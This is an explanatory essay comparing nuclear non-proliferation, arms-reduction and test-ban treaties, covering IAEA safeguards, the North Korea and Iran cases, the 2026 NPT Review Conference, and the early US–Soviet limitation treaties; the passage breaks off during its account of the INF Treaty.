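# Non-proliferation treaties, arms reduction treaties and test bans: how they differ and what could apply to AI

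## What do the three kinds of treaty forbid, and whom do they bind?

Arms control consists of agreements by which states limit the weapons that they or others build, hold or use. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it broadly to include limits on research, production, fielding and use. Under their definition, an agreement may cover a whole weapon, one of its features, or the missile that carries it. Much of the experience with arms control comes from nuclear weapons, for which states have relied mainly on three kinds of treaty.

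Under a non-proliferation treaty, states without a weapon agree not to acquire it, and holders agree not to pass it on. The leading example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under an arms limitation or reduction treaty, states that already hold a weapon cap their stocks (limitation) or cut them (reduction). New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, did both. A test ban forbids some or all test explosions or trials of a weapon, by holders and non-holders alike. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would forbid every nuclear explosion. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is instead a universal prohibition, which forbids a weapon to all parties and obliges any holder that joins to give it up.

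Two of these four treaties are not in force today. The CTBT has never taken effect, and New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding caps for the first time in more than half a century (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). At the end of September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a successor should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

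Specialists also distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of a weapon to new states, from vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. The NPT's prohibitions address the horizontal kind, and New START's limits addressed the vertical kind. According to its preamble, the CTBT affects both.

### Where each treaty acts in the life of a weapon

A weapon starts as material and know-how, and is then designed, tested, produced, deployed and used. The material for a nuclear weapon is uranium or plutonium in a form that can explode. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes acquiring this material as the hardest step, and design and assembly as relatively simple. Both metals are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

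The NPT acts mainly at this early point. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The same states promise not to make or receive a nuclear weapon and not to seek help in making one, so the prohibitions extend well beyond the material that inspectors measure.

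Few rules apply to design alone, probably because work on paper or on a computer gives an outsider little to observe. The Chemical Weapons Convention does forbid developing chemical weapons, which includes designing them. But its verification (collecting and judging evidence on whether parties keep their obligations) concentrates on things inspectors can visit and measure. The checks extend beyond the military to the civilian chemical industry worldwide, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a summary from the Pacific legal database PacLII.

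Nuclear testing is easier to observe from a distance, since an explosion sends out acoustic waves and releases particles into the air. The CTBT covers only nuclear explosions. Its Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids each party to carry out any nuclear explosion or to encourage or take part in anyone else's. A party could design, build, store and deploy nuclear weapons, and fly the missiles that carry them, without breaching that article. Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, reported that when Tonga ratified the CTBT in July 2026, Pacific governments were protesting at China's launch of a nuclear-capable missile with a dummy warhead. The treaty does not ban such a launch because it involves no nuclear explosion.

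The treaties differ most on production. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids production outright, and so does the NPT for states without nuclear weapons. New START did not ban it. Article V of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, in the copy from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research organisation, permits both sides to modernise and replace their weapons within the treaty's limits.

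New START mainly restricted deployment, which in nuclear arms control usually means that a weapon is ready to launch. Treaties of this type tend to count missiles, launchers and bombers because these are large objects that the other side can see. Lamberth and Scharre point out that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, although the parties were really worried about the nuclear warheads on them, because a rule against only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. Each side checks partly with national technical means, which are its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. The parties also need a counting rule, which sets how many weapons to attribute to a given missile, launcher or bomber. New START counted a heavy bomber as one warhead, although its maximum load is 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.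 Other agreements restrict where nuclear weapons can be deployed, keeping them off the seabed and out of space.

None of the three nuclear treaties regulates the use of weapons in war, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does, as do older agreements such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas. A 1995 protocol forbids the use of laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

### Different duties, equal limits and a common rule

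The NPT divides its parties into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and five states met that condition. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it built a bomb later. Nuclear-weapon states must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. Non-nuclear-weapon states must not acquire nuclear weapons, and only they have to accept IAEA safeguards under the treaty.

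The inequality extends to amending the treaty. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state, so each of the five has a veto. By contrast, two provisions apply to all parties, including the five. Article IV affirms their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. But Article VI sets no deadline or numerical target, while the duties of the non-nuclear states are specific and open to inspection.

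Reduction treaties usually join states of roughly equal strength and give them the same limits. New START set identical ceilings for the United States and Russia, including 1,550 deployed warheads each, and let each side choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers. It bound no other state. Equal limits make such a treaty hard to extend to a third state with a much smaller arsenal. The United States wants China in any successor, but China refuses. China has a little over 600 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times, so a common ceiling of 1,550 would let it more than double its stock. A ceiling fixed at China's present level would require very deep cuts from the other two.

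A test ban imposes the same duty on every party, but it burdens some far more than others. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), and 456 of them took place at one Soviet site, Semipalatinsk. A state that has tested many times keeps its data and proven designs, while a state that has never tested would have to trust an unproven design or risk detection. The ban also hinders nuclear-armed states that want new types of warhead, an effect the CTBT's preamble describes as constraining the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons. It least restricts an experienced nuclear-armed state that is content with the weapons it has.

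The Chemical Weapons Convention places the same obligations on every party, whether or not it has chemical weapons, while the NPT divides its parties into two classes. It also permits no stocks, unlike New START. Under Article I, as set out in *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, each party undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it owns.

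### Two ways of sorting the treaties

Lamberth and Scharre sort arms control by how much freedom it leaves states. They say non-proliferation treaties are meant to prevent access to the technology behind a weapon. Bans on development, production and stockpiling, such as those on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, forbid the weapon but not access to the underlying technology. Limitation treaties allow production but restrict quantity. A last group regulates the use of a weapon in war or bans its use entirely.

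Lamberth and Scharre's scheme has no class for test bans. Baker sorts treaties into test bans, horizontal non-proliferation treaties and American–Soviet (later American–Russian) limitation treaties, with no class for universal prohibitions or rules on use. The two works set out to answer different questions. Baker compares ways of verifying nuclear weapons treaties, and the worldwide network of sensors used for a test ban has little in common with inspectors measuring uranium at a reactor. Lamberth and Scharre ask what makes restraint succeed across many weapons, from poison gas to submarines, and much of that history consists of rules for wartime.

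Their description of non-proliferation is also a little too strong for the NPT. The treaty obliges parties to help one another with peaceful nuclear energy, and it allows them to supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states if safeguards apply to the material. It therefore puts conditions on access to nuclear technology rather than denying it, a difference that matters for anything dual-use (having both civilian and military uses). The Chemical Weapons Convention does not fit neatly either. Like the treaty on mines, it bans a weapon and leaves the underlying technology open, but it also requires monitoring of the civilian industry that could produce the weapon.

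Individual treaties also mix the types. New START had a small non-proliferation clause that barred both sides from transferring the weapons the treaty covered to third parties, except under cooperation that already existed. Its preamble cites Article VI of the NPT, so the two governments presented their reductions partly as a step toward meeting their obligations to states without nuclear weapons.

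### Joining and leaving

A government signs a treaty to signal that it accepts the text. It gives formal consent later by ratifying the treaty, usually after a vote in the legislature. The treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for entry into force.

New START needed ratification by the United States and Russia to enter into force. The two presidents signed it in April 2010, and the American Senate and the Russian Federal Assembly then debated it. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, when the two foreign ministers exchanged the ratification documents, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The NPT needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states, and it entered into force in April 1997.

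The negotiators of the CTBT set a much harder condition by requiring ratification from 44 named states, all of which took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors on the IAEA's lists. By September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 had not. The United States is one of the nine. President Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts, but the country has not ratified it.

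The treaties differ in how long they last. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date, and neither does the CTBT, according to the summary in the CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*. The NPT had a first term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties decided to extend it indefinitely. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in full.

The treaties' withdrawal clauses are almost the same. A state may leave the NPT, New START or the Chemical Weapons Convention if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must state what the events are and give three months' notice, or 90 days' under the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Article XVI*, Federation of American Scientists copy). No outside body rules on whether its reasons are good. One withdrawal would have ended New START,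 which had only two parties, while the NPT continues among the states that remain. Governments can also reduce their commitments without withdrawing, as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended its implementation of New START and revoked its ratification of the CTBT.

### Restraint without a treaty

In an export-control group, states that supply a technology coordinate what they will sell and to whom. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of certain classes of missile and is not legally binding. Buyers make no commitment under it and get nothing in return, whereas the NPT rests on a commitment by states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

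A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or notification, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. On the day New START ended, American and Russian officials agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. The dialogue may help prevent an accident, but it does not require either side to give up any warheads. Some treaties include such measures alongside their binding rules, and the CTBT has a section of its protocol for them. A moratorium is a government's own declaration that it will not test. It goes further than a confidence-building measure because it restrains conduct, but the government can end it at will.

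Lamberth and Scharre argue that legal status has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds, and that states comply mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind to a violation. They cite American and Soviet reluctance to deploy anti-satellite weapons as an example of restraint without any agreement. Their argument may hold better for simple restraint than for numerical limits. In February 2026, after reports of an informal deal to observe New START's ceilings for six months, the Kremlin's spokesman said that any extension would have to be formal. He was speaking for an interested party, but such ceilings do depend on agreed definitions, counting rules and inspection rights, which are difficult to maintain by tacit understanding.

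| | Non-proliferation treaty (NPT) | Reduction treaty (New START, expired 2026) | Test ban (CTBT, not in force) | Universal prohibition (Chemical Weapons Convention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Nearly all states, in two classes with different duties | Two holders, with equal limits | All parties, with the same duty | All parties, with the same duty |
| **What is forbidden** | Acquisition by non-holders; transfer and assistance by holders | Deployed weapons and launchers above the ceilings | Any nuclear explosion | Development, production, possession, transfer and use |
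| **What is counted or watched** | Nuclear material and the facilities that handle it | Missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads | Signs of an explosion in the ground, water and air | Stocks, weapons plants and relevant civilian chemicals |
| **Who checks** | IAEA inspectors | Each party checks the other, with national technical means and inspections | An international sensor network; on-site inspections only after entry into force | Inspectors of the treaty's own body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
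| **What holders get** | They keep their weapons and face fewer new rivals | A limit on the rival's forces and a view of them | They keep existing weapons and past test data; rivals find it harder to improve theirs | Assurance that other parties disarm too; they lose their own stock |
| **What non-holders get** | Peaceful nuclear technology, assurance about their neighbours and a promise of disarmament talks | No rights; some evidence that holders are acting on that promise | An end to test fallout and a brake on new warhead types; they lose the means of proving a design | The same legal status as former holders, in exchange for inspection of their industry |

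## How does a non-proliferation treaty stop new states getting a weapon?

A state without nuclear weapons could build one alone, build one with foreign help, or receive one from a state that has them. The NPT forbids all three, but its inspections deal almost entirely with building, which they detect by tracking uranium and plutonium. Inspectors try to notice a diversion of material early enough for other governments to react before the state can finish a weapon, but they have no power to stop the state themselves.

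### The bargain, article by article

Article I bans the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. It also bans them from helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire the weapons, including states that never joined the treaty. The ban on transferring control matters because the United States keeps nuclear weapons in several allied countries. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Western European governments defended these arrangements in 2026 as compatible with the letter of the treaty. Their argument depends on the weapons staying under American control in peacetime.

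Article II contains the matching promise by states without nuclear weapons. It covers "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so a party cannot justify building a bomb by saying it is for peaceful uses such as digging canals. India, which has never joined the treaty, described its 1974 test as a peaceful explosion. The article does not define "manufacture", so states can disagree about how much preparatory work a party may do before it breaks the promise.

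Article III leaves inspection procedures to a separate agreement, which each non-nuclear-weapon state must negotiate with the IAEA. That agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The inspection requirement covers only material in "peaceful nuclear activities", so a state could take uranium out of ordinary inspection to fuel a submarine's reactor, which is a military use but involves no explosion.

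Article IV offers peaceful nuclear technology in return. It neither lists nor excludes particular technologies, and states with enrichment plants read it as giving them a right to those plants. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that a state can therefore meet all its obligations and still come very close to assembling a bomb.

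Article VI, the disarmament article, also calls for negotiations on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. It does not require the parties to reach agreement on any subject it covers.

Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (text published by UNODA), a state that withdraws must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, which gives the Council time to respond. The article sets no penalty for leaving and does not require the state to return technology it acquired as a member.

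### Why inspectors track uranium and plutonium

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion. Enrichment raises that share, usually to between 3% and 5% for power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. It removes most of the other uranium early in the process. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kg of natural uranium, 25 kg of reactor fuel at 4%, 1.7 kg of uranium at 60%, and 1.1 kg at 90%. A state that can make its own reactor fuel has therefore already done much of the work of enriching uranium for a weapon, and as Baker notes, it can rearrange the same centrifuges to make weapons material.

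Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. It stays in the highly radioactive used fuel until a state extracts it chemically, a step called reprocessing. Some countries reprocess fuel for civilian purposes, so having a reprocessing plant does not prove that a state has a weapons programme.

Plutonium, unlike a bomb design, has to be made in a reactor and separated in a specialised plant, where inspectors can measure how much goes in and how much comes out.

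### From declaration to inspection

Under safeguards, the state first declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, uranium mills and some waste sites. It also submits the design of each facility, including the floor plan. Inspectors check the design during and after construction because they need to know every way material could leave. They sometimes use equipment that can detect alterations to a room or hidden rooms beneath it.

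Operators then keep accounts of the material in each part of the plant, and the state passes these to the IAEA. A state can lie, but Baker points out that detailed reporting forces it to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of the building that the IAEA suspected of being a secret reactor.

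Inspectors visit to compare the accounts with the material. At a power reactor, much of this is counting, because the fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers. At plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, inspectors weigh the material, measure its radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. They choose items at random so that the operator cannot predict which ones they will skip.

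Between visits, the IAEA relies on cameras in storage areas and on container seals that are hard to counterfeit and show whether anyone has tampered with them. If the seals are intact and the cameras have recorded no movement, inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge".

The IAEA inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Baker cites critics who consider these intervals out of date because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than older ones. The IAEA partly addresses this with short-notice visits to enrichment plants. Its total verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

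All these checks apply to places the state has declared. To find undeclared sites, the IAEA studies satellite images, trade records and other public information, and it receives tips from national intelligence agencies. These intelligence agencies do not have to share what they know, and documents they provide may be forged. Inspecting a suspect site can show whether the suspicion is right, because a cloth wiped over a surface may pick up particles of uranium or plutonium that the state's declaration does not explain.

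The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council if it cannot confirm that the state is complying, without having to prove that the state is making a bomb. Baker finds that in practice it has done so only in cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. The NPT sets no punishment. The IAEA can do little more than suspend assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment, and governments decide whether to impose sanctions.

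### What the accounts can miss

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity to judge how well its checks work. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the IAEA cannot rule out a state making one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235.

To check a plant's accounts, inspectors add the opening stock to everything that came in, then subtract everything that went out and the closing stock. The result should be zero, but it almost never is, because every instrument has some error and some material sticks to pipes and filters.

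Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb. The operator could remove that much in a year, and the books would look much as they do when none is missing.

The problem is worse if inspectors want to be confident. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation and errors follow a bell curve, inspectors who accept a false alarm in only 5% of years without a theft must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg (1.64 × 80). They would then have a 90% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities. According to Baker, 90% is the IAEA's standard for detecting diversion of the most sensitive materials from declared facilities.

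Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by balancing the accounts more often. A monthly balance at the same plant covers about 667 kg, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg. But an operator could take a few kilograms every month. Random monthly errors partly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg over the year. If a single badly calibrated instrument causes the errors, they are all in the same direction and add up to 80 kg again.

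Better accounting alone therefore cannot protect a plant of this size, so inspectors add their own radiation detectors, cameras and seals, and use the verified floor plan to cover the exits. These measures do not reduce the 80 kg, but a thief must now get the plutonium past a detector as well as hide the loss in the accounts. The combined chance of detection is harder to calculate than the accounting error because it depends on how well an operator can defeat the equipment.

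### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The ordinary agreement between a state and the IAEA, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, was designed to verify known facilities and gave inspectors little help in finding others. Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, yet by the early 1990s it had come close to making nuclear weapons at secret facilities. Special UN inspection teams destroyed the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA also discovered in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

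The IAEA responded with a supplementary agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare more, including certain buildings that hold no nuclear material, such as those next to a nuclear plant. Inspectors may visit nearly any location in the country, take environmental samples and interview people involved in the nuclear programme. They can do this with far less political difficulty than under the older agreement.

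Baker finds no known major failure where states have applied both agreements, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. That is encouraging, but the record would not include a secret programme that was never detected. The protocol is also voluntary. According to Robichaud's essay in Asterisk, 140 states have accepted it, and a state planning to cheat has an obvious reason not to.

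### Controls on suppliers

Article III also requires exporters to ensure that safeguards apply to nuclear supplies for non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty does not list the equipment this covers, so at first each exporter could decide for itself.

India's 1974 nuclear test persuaded exporters to be stricter, because India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. That year, exporters agreed a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The major exporters also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common guidelines for sensitive exports. The guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into national law, which customs officers can enforce.

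Supplier controls can delay a weapons programme in a state outside the NPT, which inspections under the treaty cannot do. But the controls have gaps. A.Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, ran a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Robichaud thinks the controls still worked surprisingly well, because they made a bomb slower, more expensive and riskier to build. Some developing countries have long objected that a group of supplier states is restricting technology that Article IV promised them.

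### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not conclude its safeguards agreement until 1992, long after the treaty's deadline. Inspectors soon found that its plutonium declaration did not match their samples, and they asked to visit two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the three-month notice period ended, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme.

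That agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The other parties have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

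The inspections worked in that they exposed the false declaration more than a decade before the test. But governments did not use that time to stop the programme, and Article X gave North Korea a legal way to leave the treaty and keep its reactor, plutonium and trained staff.

### Iran and the effect of air strikes

Iran is still a party to the NPT, but inspectors can no longer account for its most sensitive nuclear material. The IAEA's board first reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply with its demands. A 2015 agreement suspended those sanctions and limited Iranian enrichment to 3.67%. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. The sanctions returned in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

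On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because, since 2019, it had not fully cooperated over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and the visit never took place. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

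An IAEA report of November 2026, printed in Persian in Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes what followed. The IAEA halted its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September Iran and the IAEA signed a framework in Cairo for resuming inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not touched (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the framework on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran's nuclear programme.

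A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. By November inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025, and in the previous quarter they had inspected only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

The strikes did set back Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025. In October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

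But the IAEA also lost track of the uranium that Iran had already enriched. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% just before the first attacks. At 60%, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. It would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot go there to check. It also does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

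In November the IAEA reported that it could not conclude "that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors can no longer tell from declarations, measurements and seals whether Iran has diverted any. Even if they return, they will have to establish a new starting inventory among damaged buildings, and the bombing may have buried any missing uranium, or Iran may have moved it.

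Iran's foreign ministry spokesman blamed the alleged non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot fully explain it, because the board's finding came a day before the bombing and concerned older questions. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", but the United States, Britain, France and Germany cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains.

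Iran's fear of further attacks is harder to dismiss. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, reports that Iran's mission in Vienna claimed in November that inspectors' information could help an enemy choose targets. The editorial argues that openness is the best protection against attack. Yet Israel and the United States bombed facilities that Iran had declared and the IAEA had inspected. Other governments may conclude that declaring a site can make it easier to attack, which would weaken the first step of the safeguards system.

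On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) described the move as largely symbolic because Russia and China, which both voted against it, can veto sanctions. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament have since debated leaving the NPT. Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports that in late November the foreign ministry's spokesman said the ministry had received no notice of a decision to withdraw and that Iran still considered itself bound. Around the end of the month the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation added the condition that the IAEA must condemn the attacks before any inspections.

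### The charge of discrimination

Critics say the NPT is unfair because it divides its parties into two classes. The main answer is that Article VI presents this inequality as temporary, but critics reply that the five nuclear-weapon states have had more than half a century to act on the article. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) argues that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying. No nuclear-armed states are currently negotiating limits or cuts with one another.

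The five nuclear-weapon states accept that Article VI binds them but blame one another for the lack of progress on disarmament. At the 2026 Review Conference, the American delegate criticised China's nuclear build-up and said his government had proposed talks among all five. China's delegate called the proposal an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. Russia and China regretted that the United States had not accepted Russia's offer to observe New START's limits for another year.

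The wording of Article VI helps the five nuclear-weapon states, because a state can pursue negotiations in good faith without reaching agreement. Their conduct at the conference makes good faith harder to claim. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft final document. Both write for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such commitments, but the official summary in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes many of the same cuts. The later text dropped or weakened an early draft's references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a moratorium on producing fissile material, as well as the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

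Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the five that they were wrong to expect others to keep their non-proliferation promises even if the five neglected disarmament. But no state has left the treaty over Article VI, and many states without nuclear weapons have their own security reasons for staying in. Neglecting disarmament may do more damage by making those states less willing to accept new duties, such as the Additional Protocol, than by driving them to build bombs.

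### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and, by custom, seek consensus on a final document. They failed in 2015, when the United States objected to a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. They failed again in 2022, when Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row without a final document.

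Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, had cut the draft from thirteen pages to eight to try to reach agreement. He dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme and another on safety at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, apparently because Russia objected. The main remaining obstacle was paragraph 15, which read "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

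Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities. Viet saw no middle ground and never put the draft forward for adoption. He has said that no single state blocked it, while the American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage.

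The failure changed nobody's legal obligations, because the treaty does not depend on a final document. But non-holders missed out on a modest gain, since the draft would have set aside time at the next conference for governments to question the five in person about their national reports on carrying out the treaty. With Japan's support, the United States tried to save the part of the draft on improving the review process by making it a separate decision. Russia and China opposed splitting the text, and the proposal failed. The next conference is due in 2031.

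## How does a treaty cap or cut existing arsenals?

The NPT's disarmament article sets no numerical limits. Limits on the two largest arsenals came from a series of treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, that began in 1972. The early agreements limited only what satellites could photograph. The two governments first agreed to inspections in 1987, for intermediate-range missiles, and later allowed them for long-range ones. Baker finds that every strong verification system in nuclear arms control grew out of a weaker one.

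### SALT I and the launcher freeze

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. One, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a crew fires a missile. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. American negotiators could accept the smaller number partly because the agreement did not cover bombers, in which the United States was well ahead.

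The Soviet Union would not admit foreign inspectors, so each side checked the other with satellites. Both promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. Launchers were easier to spot than warheads because a silo takes a long time to dig and cannot move, and a missile submarine spends years in a shipyard, while a warhead is small enough to travel in a lorry. The number of launchers also limits how many warheads a state can fire at once. A state with 3,000 warheads but only 1,000 launchers for single-warhead missiles can fire 1,000 warheads in a first salvo.

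That reasoning fails if one missile carries several warheads. By 1972 the United States was already deploying missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union soon followed. A country that replaces 1,000 single-warhead missiles with 1,000 three-warhead missiles triples its warheads without adding a launcher. Both sides made such replacements, and their warhead numbers rose by thousands while they complied with the freeze. They had discussed a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles but never agreed on one.

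SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, tried to limit missiles with multiple warheads by counting them by type. If a side had ever tested a type with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, because satellite images could not show what an individual missile carried. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but later negotiators kept the idea of counting by type.

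The other 1972 agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences. It allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Without such a limit, each side would have had a reason to keep adding offensive missiles. If a state needs 500 warheads to get through and its rival can stop half, it has to fire 1,000.

### The INF Treaty and the first inspectors

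The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them by the middle of 1991. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling because finding one banned missile proves a violation, while proving that a state has exceeded a limit of 700 missiles requires counting all of them.

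The Soviet Union now accepted inspectors. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other side's inspectors checked the declarations and watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. Inspectors could visit former missile bases at short notice, and each side kept a permanent team outside the gates of one missile factory in the other country. The American team went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the plant still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20.

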